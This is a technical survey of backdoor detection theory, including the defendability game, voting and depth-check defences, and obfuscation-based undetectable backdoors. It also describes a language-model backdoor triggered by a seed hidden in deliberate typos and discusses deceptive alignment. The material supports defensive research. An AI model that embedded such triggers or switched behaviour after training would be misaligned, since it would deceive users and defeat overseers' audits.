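The theorem has limited relevance to deception. It shows that a model with a clean training record can still have bad inputs that nobody planted. But a colliding pair is only two inputs the model fails to distinguish, and the theorem gives no reason to think that honest training also produces models that pursue a different goal on certain inputs.

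### Image classifiers that people actually train

Two papers extend the sparse PCA approach to trained image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that telling their backdoored model from a clean copy with random noise added to its weights is as hard as sparse PCA. The proof relies on assumptions about how confidently the original model classifies. Their experiments test only how often the triggers work, whether three existing detectors find the backdoor, and whether it survives fine-tuning. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable, and test its success rate and its resistance to several defences.

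The proof by Choudhary and colleagues covers networks whose layers become very wide, and their own measurements suggest that the tested networks are too small for it to apply. On photographs of house numbers, one type of backdoored network was right 85.2% of the time on average, while its clean counterpart with added noise was right 94.3% of the time, so a defender could often have told them apart by measuring accuracy. Eggen and colleagues also object to the comparison because ordinary training doesn't produce models with noise added to their weights.

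Eggen and colleagues argue that trained networks already contain directions that an attacker can exploit, which "need not be planted, only identified". Their results support this in only some cases. They ran the same triggered images through clean and backdoored versions of a network. Triggers meant to make the network classify cars as trucks fooled the clean version 91% of the time and the backdoored one 95% of the time, so the attacker hardly needed to change the model. For one pair of blood cell types, the rates were 0% and 89%, so nearly all of the effect came from the tampering.

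## When a trigger can be caught as it arrives: the defendability game

The backdoors described so far defeat testers who have only the model and must decide whether someone tampered with it. In dynamic detection, the defender also has a particular input to judge. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of success then depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class of functions the model belongs to, multiplied by the rate at which the backdoored model disagrees with the clean one.

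### The game, move by move

An attacker and a defender play a game using a class F of functions that take an n-bit string and output 0 or 1. In the loan example, F could be the set of all models with a given architecture, and each input is an application.

1. The defender commits to a detection strategy, and the attacker learns what it is.
2. The attacker chooses a data distribution D and an original function f from F.
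3. Chance draws the trigger, x*, from D.
4. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F.
5. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*.
6. The defender accepts or rejects.

The backdoored function is ε-valid if

P[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

f* must differ from f on the trigger and agree with f on all but a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender should accept f and reject f*. If the coin selects an f* that isn't ε-valid, the defender wins whatever they answer.

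The defender receives a function f′ and an input x′. They have the full description of f′, know ε, and can draw any number of random inputs from D, labelled by f′, but they have no clean copy to compare f′ with. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so every class is defendable with confidence 1/2.

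These rules favour the attacker in most respects. The attacker has unlimited computing time, needs the backdoor to work on only one input, and can tailor f* to that input. The attacker also chooses f* directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* points out that someone who can only corrupt training data never does this. The attacker's main limitation is that they can't pick the trigger.

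Restricting the output to a single bit matters less than it might seem. The Alignment Research Center suggests imagining a defender who reads a language model's answer one bit at a time.

### Why chance has to pick the trigger

Christiano and colleagues use a simple class to explain the random draw. For each string a, let 1_a be the function that outputs 1 on a and 0 on every other string, and let F be the set of these functions. No function in F outputs 1 on two different strings, so the VC dimension is 1. Let D be the uniform distribution over the roughly one million 20-bit strings.

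Suppose the attacker could choose the trigger. They pick two random strings, a and c, set f = 1_a and f* = 1_c, and name a as the trigger. The two functions disagree only on a and c, about two inputs in a million. The defender receives either 1_a with a random string or 1_c with the string a. Either way, they see the indicator function of one random string and a second, unrelated random string, so they can do essentially no better than guess. The attack works by removing the unusual value that f had at a. It also works if the trigger is random but the attacker may choose f after seeing it, because they can then set f = 1_x*.

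Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose f = 1_a before x* is drawn at random. x* equals a in about one game in a million. In all other games f(x*) = 0, so f* must output 1 on x*, and 1_x* is the only function in F that does. A defender who rejects whenever f′(x′) = 1 loses less than one game in a million.

The theorem covers only triggers drawn at random from D. Snoogle's customers make triggers by editing their applications, so the theorem guarantees nothing about those triggers. Christiano and colleagues see the same gap in the analogy with deceptive alignment, where the trigger need not be random.

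### A limit on every defender

Write d for the VC dimension of F. The theorem gives the best confidence that any defender with unlimited computing time can achieve:

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)).

The Θ means that the failure rate is within a constant factor of d·ε. The proof combines an attack that no defender can beat with a defence that nearly matches it.

The attacker takes d inputs on which F can produce every possible labelling and sets one of them aside as s. They give each of the other d − 1 inputs probability ε under D, and give s the remaining probability. They then choose f by labelling s with 0 and tossing a fair coin for each of the other labels. If the trigger is one of those other inputs, f* is f with that label flipped. This changes the output on a single input of probability ε, so f* is ε-valid.

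Suppose f labels three inputs, s, a and b, as 0, 1, 0. If the trigger is a, then f* labels them 0, 0, 0. A defender who receives this function along with the input a can't tell whether the function is backdoored, because the attacker was just as likely to have started with 0, 0, 0. In general, a label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 is still equally likely to be either after it is flipped. The defender can therefore only guess on any input except s, where accepting is always right.

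Inputs other than s occur with probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender loses half of those games, so they lose at least (d − 1)ε/2 of all games. If (d − 1)ε is 1 or more, the attacker can leave s out of D, and the defender then wins each game with probability 1/2. Computing time and access to the full description of f′ don't help the defender, because the labels carry no information about which case they are in.

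### Relearning the function and taking a vote

The defender predicts what f would output on x′ and rejects x′ if f′(x′) is different. The defender may not have f, but f′ agrees with f almost everywhere, so a modest random sample labelled by f′ probably has exactly the labels that f would give.

Christiano and colleagues make the prediction with a method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. The method uses m − 1 random examples to predict the label of one more random input, with an error probability of at most d/m.

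Cutoff rules on a number line, which have VC dimension 1, show where this bound comes from. A predictor is given m random points with one label hidden, and it predicts that label from the others. The other labels determine the hidden one unless the hidden point is the last 1 or the first 0. If the predictor answers 0 in those cases, it is wrong only when the hidden point is the last 1. Each of the m points is equally likely to be hidden, so the probability of error is at most 1/m. For a class of VC dimension d, the method chooses its answers in the ambiguous cases so that it would mislabel at most d of the m points if each were hidden in turn.

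A larger sample makes d/m smaller, but it is also more likely to include an input on which f and f* disagree, and one such example may spoil the prediction. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) examples, which keeps the chance of including one at or below 1/5. That is still too high to trust a single prediction, so the defender makes r predictions, each from a fresh sample, and takes a majority vote.

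The vote can fail in two situations:

- **The function is clean.** On average, at most a share d/m of the votes are wrong. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. The chance that half the votes are wrong is therefore at most 2d/m.
- **The function is backdoored.** If half the votes are wrong, then either a quarter of the samples were spoiled, or a quarter of the predictions would have been wrong even with f's own labels. Markov's inequality bounds the chance of the latter by 4d/m. The samples are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a quarter were spoiled by exp(−r/200). With 2,000 votes, that is less than 1 in 20,000.

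The coin toss makes the two situations equally likely, so the overall failure rate is about 3d/m when there are enough votes to make the Hoeffding term negligible. Since m is greater than 1/(5ε), this rate is below 15dε.

The 4d/m bound requires the trigger to be random. The attacker fixes f before x* is drawn, so x* is a random input independent of f, and the predictor's guarantee applies to it. An attacker who could choose x* could look for an input that the predictor gets wrong.

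Taking more votes doesn't reduce the terms that come from Markov's inequality, because all the votes are about the same x′, and an input that is hard to predict from one sample may be hard to predict from most of them. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022), in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, also prove that some versions of the prediction method with the best possible average error have no better high-probability guarantee than Markov's inequality gives. This doesn't affect the defence's proof, which uses only the average error.

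The idea of voting comes from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, the attacker replaces a share η of the training examples to cause a mistake on one particular test input. The learner splits the n examples into about 7ηn parts, trains on each part separately, and takes a majority vote. If the attacker replaces 100 examples out of a million, the learner makes 700 parts of about 1,430 examples each, and at least 600 of them stay clean. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the error is at most 42ηd, and that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The defendability game needs a separate proof because its attacker rewrites the function itself, so bad examples appear in the defender's samples by chance.

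### What the bound gives in numbers

With the explicit constants in the proof, the vote's guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate is about 30 times the rate that an attacker can force.

| VC dimension | Disagreement rate ε | Failure an attacker can force | Failure guaranteed by the defence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.00005% | 0.0015% |
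| 1 billion | 1 in a million | 50% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 3.3 in a trillion | 0.17% | 5% |

With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a disagreement rate of one in a million, each vote needs 200,000 examples, so 2,000 votes need 400 million. With a VC dimension of one billion, lowering the guarantee to 5% requires an ε of about 3.3 × 10^(−12), and each vote needs 60 billion examples.

The Alignment Research Center says a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so a VC dimension of one billion would correspond to a small language model. It adds that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks. The defence works by learning, so it does better than its guarantee to the extent that networks learn from fewer examples than theory requires.

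The failure rate in the table averages false alarms and missed triggers as if they were equally common. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the proof allows the defender to reject up to 1% of clean inputs and miss up to 2% of triggers. A bank that received a million ordinary applications might have to review 10,000 of them by hand to have a good chance of catching a single trigger.

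Rarer disagreement helps this defender. A tester who searches for triggers at random needs about a billion tries, on average, to find one that occurs once in a billion inputs. In the game, by contrast, the suspect input has already arrived, and a smaller ε only restricts the attacker. The defender can then draw larger samples that are still unlikely to include a disagreement, and predict f more accurately. Cutting ε by a factor of 1,000 cuts the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate by the same factor, although each vote then needs 1,000 times as many examples. Christiano and colleagues call a backdoored function with ε well below 1/d "strange", meaning that relearning it from a sample tends to produce a more normal function without the backdoor.

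The vote uses only the outputs of f′ on random inputs and on x′, plus knowledge of the class and of ε, so it doesn't require white-box access. The attack works even against defenders who read the model's whole description. For a defender with unlimited computing time, reading the model can therefore reduce the worst-case failure rate by a factor of about 30 at most. It may help a defender with limited time much more, because that defender may be unable to carry out the learning.

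### Averaging over nearby functions

Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that doesn't learn from samples. The defender chooses a function h from F at random, with probability proportional to

P(h)·exp(−m·|h − f′|).

Here |h − f′| is the probability that h and f′ disagree on a random input from D, P is a set of starting weights for the functions in F, and m controls how strongly the choice of h favours functions close to f′. The defender accepts if h(x′) = f′(x′) and rejects otherwise.

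Consider, as an example, the indicator functions on 20-bit strings, each of which outputs 1 on a single string and 0 on the rest. Any two of them disagree on two strings, so we set ε = 2/2^20 and m = 1/ε. With equal starting weights, f′ gets a weight of 1, and each of the million or so other functions gets a weight of e^(−1), or about 0.37. The defender almost always draws one of the others, which almost always outputs 0 on x′. If f′ = 1_x* and x′ = x*, then f′ outputs 1, so the two outputs almost always differ and the defender rejects x′.

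The general argument compares drawing h around f* with drawing it around f. Since f* and f are at most ε apart, replacing one with the other changes the distance to each h by at most ε and the weight of each h by a factor of at most e^(mε). Turning the weights into probabilities can add another factor of the same size. The chance that h is wrong about f(x*) is therefore at most e^(2mε) times what it would be if the defender had drawn h around f. In that case, the chance is the average distance between h and f, because x* is a random input relative to f.

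A larger m brings h closer to f on average but also increases e^(2mε). Setting m = 1/ε limits this factor to e², about 7.4. With suitable starting weights, the failure rate is then at most a constant times dε·log(1/(dε)). When d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, this bound is about seven times dε, ignoring constants, because of the logarithm.

In exchange, the defender needs only one draw instead of many rounds of learning. Christiano and colleagues hope that a practical version could avoid training from scratch, for instance by making small random changes to the weights of f′. The defender can also check whether the method suits the function they have been given by measuring the average distance between f′ and functions drawn around it. When mε is small, this is a good estimate of the same average around f.

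The same weighting also helps against poisoned data when the labels are noisy and no hypothesis fits them perfectly. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) pick a hypothesis with probability proportional to the exponential of minus its error on the training data. They prove that the attacker can add an error of at most about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do much better. The learner has to be randomized, because an attacker can drive the error of any deterministic learner close to 1. Noise makes defence harder. With d = 25 and η at one in 10,000, √(dη) is 5%, while dη, the rate without noise, is 0.25%. The defendability theorem rules out such noise by assuming that f and f* both belong to F.

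### From efficient learning to efficient defence

The prediction method behind the theorem takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also define a version for defenders with limited computing time. They call a class efficiently defendable if there are a polynomial p and a strategy running in time polynomial in n and 1/δ that wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ). The definition has to limit ε because the attack on the labels beats even a defender with unlimited time when ε is large compared with 1/d.

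Any class with an efficient PAC learner is efficiently defendable. The defender runs the same vote but replaces the slow prediction method with the PAC learner:

1. Ask the learner for a hypothesis with error at most δ/12, and allow it to fail with probability at most δ/12. Its prediction on a random input is then wrong with probability at most δ/6.
2. Require ε to be so small that 1/(5ε) examples are enough for the learner. The number it needs is polynomial in n and 1/δ, so this requirement fits the definition.
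3. Take slightly more than 200·ln(1/δ) votes.

Wrong predictions now contribute at most δ/2 to the failure rate, by the same use of Markov's inequality. Spoiled samples contribute less than δ/2, so the total is below δ.

For example, let F contain the rules on 100 bits that output 1 exactly when every bit on some list is 1. A fast learner starts with all 100 bits on its list and crosses off any bit that is 0 in an example labelled 1. The remaining list fits every example. For a failure rate of 1%, the error and failure probability passed to the learner are both 1/1,200. Since F contains 2^100 rules, the bound for finite classes then gives about 92,000 examples per vote. The defender needs 922 votes, or about 85 million examples in total. This defense works against any backdoor that changes at most about two outputs in a million.

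The defender needs only predictions, so the learner's hypothesis can take any form. Many proofs that a class is hard to learn therefore don't apply here, because they cover only learners that must express their answer in a particular form. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a 2025 survey, contrasts these with proofs that certain functions are inherently unpredictable, which require stronger, cryptographic assumptions. Only such unpredictability rules out the learning-based defence. Even then, a different defence may work, because some classes are easier to defend than to learn. For others, no efficient defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions.

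## Defenders who read the code: decision trees and obfuscated circuits

The voting defence uses only a model's outputs, and it can need millions of them to judge one input. A defender who has the model's full description may do better by looking at how the model computes its answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that for decision trees, the defender only has to follow the suspect input through the model once. They also prove that if two cryptographic tools exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits, even when the defender can read the whole circuit.

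### How deep an input goes in a tree

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time. Each result leads either to another check or to a leaf, which gives the output. A tree's size is its number of leaves, and a leaf's depth is the number of different bits the tree checks on the way there. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth d receives a fraction 2^(−d) of them, so a leaf at depth 3 receives one in eight.

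Suppose a loan model is a decision tree f that takes a 20-bit application and approves it if the first two bits are both 1. The tree needs only three leaves, none deeper than 2. Suppose also that a randomly drawn trigger x* begins with 00, so f rejects it. The attacker wants a tree f* that approves x* and agrees with f on every other string, so f* has to check all 20 bits before it approves x*.

| Inputs that reach the leaf | Depth | Share of inputs | Output of f* |
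|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with 11 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Begin with 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Begin with 0 and first differ from x* at bit k (one leaf for each k from 2 to 20) | k | 2^(−k) | 0 |
| x* itself | 20 | 2^(−20) | 1 |

This tree has 22 leaves. Suppose the defender knows that no tree in the class has more, and rejects any input that reaches depth 9 or more. The defender then rejects x* when given f* and accepts every input when given f.

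The attacker could make the defender raise false alarms by starting from a more complicated f that has deep leaves of its own. But at most 1 in 512 random inputs reaches any given leaf at depth 9 or more, so 22 such leaves would together receive at most 4.3% of inputs.

The attacker could also try to keep x* at a shallow leaf in f*. Say x* reaches depth a in f and depth b in f*. Any input that matches x* on all the bits checked along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* disagree on it too. Such inputs make up at least 2^(−(a+b)) of the total. If f* may differ from f on at most one input in 2^20, then a + b must be at least 20. The trigger x* is random, so at least 95.7% of the time it reaches depth 8 or less in f. It then reaches depth 12 or more in f*, and the defender rejects it.

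For trees with at most s leaves and a failure rate of δ, the defender rejects when 2^(−depth) is at most δ/s. The same argument works whenever f* differs from f at a rate ε below δ²/s².

For the depth check, the defender runs the tree only on x′ and draws no examples. Learning algorithms for trees generally need a number of labels at least proportional to the size of the problem, so no defence based on learning can be as fast. Christiano and colleagues don't know of an efficient algorithm that learns these trees from random examples alone. An efficient algorithm does exist for learners who can choose their inputs, and a defender who has the tree can run the tree on any input. So an efficient learning-based defence exists, but it takes far more computation than the depth check.

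The depth check does tolerate less disagreement than the voting defence with unlimited time. For trees with 1,000 leaves on 100 input bits, and a failure rate of 1%, the depth check requires ε to be below one in 10 billion. There are fewer than about 2^9,640 such trees, so their VC dimension is at most about 9,640, and the voting defence could tolerate roughly 700 times as much.

The check also relies on uniform inputs. If the 20 bits of each application always matched one another, half of all applications could reach a leaf at depth 20, so a deep leaf would no longer be a sign of a rare input. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant on large blocks of inputs, perhaps even for non-uniform inputs.

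A mechanistic defence exploits the way a model computes its answer on the given input. The interest in such defences comes from deceptive alignment. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model, relearning that model from its outputs might produce another one. But a deceptive model needs some mechanism for recognising that training is over, and that mechanism would be active on a trigger and inactive on most random inputs. A defence that measured that activity directly, as checking depth does in a decision tree, would have a better chance of working on real models. Few mechanistic defences are known so far.

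### Functions that are easy to defend and hard to learn

Defence can be faster than learning for decision trees, but that result doesn't establish that an efficient defence can exist where no efficient learner does. Christiano and colleagues prove that one can in the random oracle model, an idealised setting in which every program can consult the same black box, which returns an independent coin toss for each string.

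Their class has one function for each n-bit key K. The function takes an n-bit input x and returns the oracle's bit for K followed by x. With n = 20, the functions for two different keys disagree on about 524,000 of the million or so inputs, rarely over 2,000 more or fewer. The attacker needs two functions that agree on almost every input, and the class has no such pair, so a defender who accepts every input wins.

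Learning these functions is computationally infeasible, even though a few dozen examples would usually be enough to determine the key. The oracle's answers for wrong keys give no hint of the right one, so a learner has to try keys one at a time. Christiano and colleagues prove that no learner succeeds in 1.5^n steps. With 100-bit keys, a learner could try fewer than one key in a trillion in that time.

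The defender wins here only because the attacker has no valid move, which Christiano and colleagues find unsatisfying. In a modified class, each function also stores one special input and the output to return for it. The attacker can now always insert a backdoor by storing x*, and the defender can always catch it by checking whether x′ is the stored input. The defender therefore wins by detecting a backdoor, although detection is easy because the class forces the attacker to store the trigger explicitly. Christiano and colleagues still call the example somewhat contrived.

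Real computers also have no random oracle. A fixed table of coin tosses could replace it, but the table would need 2^(2n) entries, or about a trillion for n = 20. A pseudorandom function would take far less space. It has a secret key and is quick to compute, and no efficient tester without the key can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that, if one-way functions exist, some class built this way is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Their proof doesn't carry over directly, because two keys of a pseudorandom function might give nearly the same function, and the attacker could then switch between them.

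### A backdoor that obfuscation hides

A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. The Alignment Research Center says circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. For polynomial-size circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can win the game noticeably more than half the time, even with access to the whole circuit and the suspect input.

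An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing its outputs. If two circuits have the same size and the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, "x₁ AND x₂" has the same outputs as "NOT (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂)", so if we pad the shorter circuit to equal size and obfuscate both, no efficient test can tell which original each came from. Boaz Barak and colleagues began the study of such obfuscators in 2001. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build an efficient one from well-studied hardness assumptions.

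The attack also needs a puncturable pseudorandom function. Whoever holds the function's key K can puncture it at a point x*, producing a new key that computes the function everywhere except at x*. To someone who has only the punctured key, the function's value at x* looks like a random bit.

One-way functions are enough to build a puncturable pseudorandom function. Take a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of a seed, and use K as the first seed. To evaluate the function on x, stretch the seed, keep the left half if the first bit of x is 0 and the right half if it is 1, then do the same for each remaining bit. The output is the first bit of the final seed. To puncture K at the three-bit input 010, discard K and keep only the seeds reached after 1, 00 and 011. Every three-bit string except 010 begins with one of these, so the remaining seeds are enough to compute the function on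 all the other inputs. For 100-bit inputs, the punctured key consists of 100 seeds.

Write F_K for the function with key K. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker takes D to be uniform, picks K at random, and lets f be an obfuscated circuit for F_K.
2. After seeing x*, the attacker punctures K there. They write a circuit that outputs a stored bit on x* and uses the punctured key on everything else. The stored bit is the opposite of F_K(x*).
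3. The attacker obfuscates this circuit to get f*.

The two functions disagree only on x*, so ε is 2^(−n). To show that the defender can't tell the two cases apart, the proof introduces an intermediate circuit, f̃, which has the same construction as f* but stores the correct bit. The proof then goes from one case to the other in small steps.

| The defender receives | Change from the row above | Why no efficient test notices the change |
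|---|---|---|
| f and a fresh random input | | |
| f and x* | The input is now the trigger | x* is also a random input, and f doesn't depend on it |
| f̃ and x* | The circuit uses a punctured key and stores the correct bit for x* | f and f̃ have the same outputs, so obfuscation hides the difference |
| f* and x* | The stored bit is now wrong | To someone with only the punctured key, the correct bit looks random |

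For the last step, suppose a defender could tell f̃ from f*. Someone with the punctured key, x* and a bit b could then store b in the circuit, obfuscate it and use the defender's answer to guess whether b was the correct value or a coin toss. Because a coin toss is right half the time, their advantage would be half the defender's. That would still be noticeable, which puncturing rules out. The defender's total advantage is at most the sum of the advantages at each step, all of which are negligible.

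The proof needs both obfuscation and puncturing. If the circuit were not obfuscated, a reader would see x* written in it. But obfuscation only guarantees that two circuits can't be told apart if they agree on every input, and f and f* disagree on x*, so without puncturing the guarantee would not apply to them. The Alignment Research Center notes that a private puncturable function, whose punctured key hides which point is missing, might also be enough for the attack.

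The defender is limited only by computing time. With unlimited time, the voting defence would fail less than once in 10^19 games for 100-bit inputs and a VC dimension of one billion. The attack also depends on the defender not knowing K. Anyone who had K could detect the trigger immediately by computing F_K(x′) and comparing it with the circuit's output.

This attack is stronger than the signature backdoor in that the obfuscated circuit contains nothing an efficient reader could use to flag the triggers. With the signature backdoor, a reader who recognises the signature check in the code can run it on each input to find them.

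### Backdoors in obfuscated neural networks

Developers can convert a neural network into a circuit and back with only a small error, so obfuscation can also hide a backdoor in a network. Kalavasis and colleagues consider developers who train a network by any method, convert it to a circuit, obfuscate the circuit, and convert the result back to a network before release. A dishonest developer follows the same steps but adds a backdoor just before obfuscating.

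The backdoored circuit stores a string r of, say, 256 bits. It reads 128 of the input's lowest-order bits as a seed, stretches them with a pseudorandom generator, and compares the result with r. If the two match and another group of low-order bits holds a valid signature on the rest of the input, the circuit gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise it gives the clean output. The attacker made r by stretching a secret seed, so they know which seed to put in the input.

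To see why the backdoor is undetectable, suppose r were 256 truly random bits. The generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so almost certainly no seed would produce r. The added code would then never take effect, and the circuit would have the same outputs as a clean one, so obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. No efficient test can distinguish a random r from one the attacker made by stretching a seed, so no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an obfuscated clean one.

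Kalavasis and colleagues explain that an ordinary hard puzzle couldn't replace the generator. For any fixed puzzle that has a solution, some test with that solution built in would expose the backdoor. The proof needs puzzles that the attacker can draw at random, with solvable and unsolvable versions that look alike.

They also extend the attack to language models. Text has no low-order bits, so they assume that a string of bits can be hidden in a prompt some other way, for instance by choosing whether to make a common typo in each of a series of words. A prompt that hides the secret seed switches the system from an honest model to a malicious one stored in the same circuit. With one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need 128 words that the attacker could misspell. This version has no signature, so anyone who learned the seed could activate the malicious model.

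The theorem makes the strong assumption that honest developers obfuscate their models too. If they released ordinary weights, an auditor could reject every obfuscated network without detecting a backdoor in any of them. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest developers have a reason to obfuscate, because it would let customers run a model on their own machines without learning its design or recovering its training data from the weights. But an auditor who accepts this argument loses most of the benefit of having the weights. The circuit theorem of Christiano and colleagues has a similar limitation, because the clean function f in their attack is also an obfuscated circuit.

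The network result is also only about deciding whether a model has a backdoor. It doesn't prove that a trigger is hard to handle when it arrives. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise to the input would scramble the low-order bits, and that a second language model could correct the typos, but they expect modified attacks could get around these fixes.

### A formula in which every gate looks normal

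Boolean formulas lie between decision trees and general circuits. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Formulas of polynomial size can compute the same functions as polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest chain of gates grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

To extend the depth check to formulas, the defender can look at the values each gate receives while the formula processes x′, and reject if any gate receives a combination that would almost never occur on a random input. Thomas Read found a backdoor that defeats this check, and Christiano and colleagues include it in their paper.

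With four bits, the clean formula is f = x₃x₄, where writing two terms together means AND. The backdoored formula is

f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃,

where ∨ means OR. Multiplying out the brackets gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₃x₄, so f* differs from f only on the input 1110. On that input, the six gates of f* receive the following combinations.

| Gate | Its inputs on 1110 | Share of random inputs that give the same combination |
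|---|---|---|
| g₁ = x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| g₂ = x₁ OR g₁ | 1, 0 | 3/8 |
| g₃ = g₂ AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 3/8 |
| g₄ = x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| g₅ = g₃ OR g₄ | 1, 0 | 1/4 |
| g₆ = g₅ AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 5/16 |

The same construction works for any number of bits. With 100 bits, the only trigger is 99 ones followed by a zero, and a random input matches it with probability 2^(−100). Yet at every gate, each possible combination of input values occurs on at least one in eight random inputs.

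The intermediate results are 1 on the trigger because all the earlier bits are 1, but on random inputs they are often 1 because the last bit is 1. A defender who looks at one gate at a time can't tell these cases apart.

If the defender multiplies out the brackets first, the backdoor becomes obvious, because the formula then contains the AND of the first 99 bits, which is 1 on the trigger and almost never 1 otherwise. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic defence for formulas might begin with this kind of rewriting. However, multiplying out brackets can make a formula exponentially longer, so a defender would need a better way to find a form that exposes the backdoor.

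Comparing distant parts of the formula would also expose this backdoor. On the trigger, the last bit is 0 while the outermost bracket is 1, and a random 100-bit input has only a 2^(−99) chance of producing that pair. But an attacker might be able to hide a backdoor from every pairwise check by spreading it over three or more places, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of places.

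Whether any efficient defence works for logarithmic-depth circuits still appears to be open. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits if discrete cube roots are hard to compute, that is, if it is hard to recover a number from the remainder its cube leaves when divided by a large number with unknown factors. An efficient defence would therefore make them a natural example of circuits that can be defended but not learned efficiently, which the random oracle construction doesn't provide. The obfuscation theorem doesn't rule out such a defence, because an obfuscator may turn a shallow circuit into a deep one.

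### Estimating rare behavior from the weights

For neural networks, researchers have tried detectors that look for unusual internal activity. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports that such detectors separate normal from anomalous inputs well on some tasks but not on others. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue that obfuscation can defeat methods based on a network's internal activations. They propose checking whether a set of trusted examples can account for the model's output.

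The depth check is reliable because a defender can read off from a tree exactly how rare each path is, and these detectors have no equivalent. Theorists are now trying to calculate such probabilities for neural networks from their weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of what this could achieve. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10^(−18). Estimating the same probability by sampling whole outcomes would take about 10^18 samples.

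The post conjectures that an algorithm using this kind of reasoning can estimate any network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time, given the right explanation of the network's structure. This explanation would be about as long as the network's own description and need not make sense to a person. The algorithm must deduce its estimate from the structure, and may not assume that the inputs it has tried are typical. If it ran 100 inputs, got 1 each time and had no structural reason to expect more ones, it would count only those 100 toward its estimate.

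*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of fully connected layers. The method starts with the known input distribution and calculates how each layer changes its averages, correlations and more complex statistics of the same family, without running any input through the network. For random weights, a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, it is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

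In tests, the advantage over sampling shrank as networks got deeper. With layers 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

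These results are for networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a known bell-curve distribution. The center's post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction and leaves trained networks for later work. Wu and colleagues expect that handling trained networks, or networks chosen by an adversary, will require access to the process that trained or selected them.

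The Alignment Research Center has a version of its conjecture for this situation. In this version, a second algorithm monitors the training process and builds the explanation as training proceeds, using about as much computation as the training. In the obfuscation attack, an algorithm that monitored the attacker would have access to the key K.

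## Removing a backdoor without finding it

Overwriting the first bit neutralised the backdoor in the four-bit example, but only because the operator knew that this bit didn't affect the right answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues neutralise backdoors using other kinds of knowledge about the right answers. Their methods treat clean and backdoored models in exactly the same way, so they work even on backdoors that no efficient test can detect. The researchers borrow Or Zamir's comparison to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

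### An adder that corrects itself

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, so that results wrap around as on a clock with n hours. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, pick a random number u and compute

C(x, +, y) = P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) ).

The two u's cancel. Modulo 100, with x = 37, y = 45 and u = 80, the inner calls give 17 and 65, and the outer call gives 82.

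If the errors are independent, all three calls are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so C is wrong at most about 39% of the time. That is worse than a single call to P, but repeating C helps because each run calls P on different inputs, whereas repeating a call to P on the same input always gives the same answer. The majority answer from 101 runs of C is wrong at most about 1% of the time, and more runs reduce the error further.

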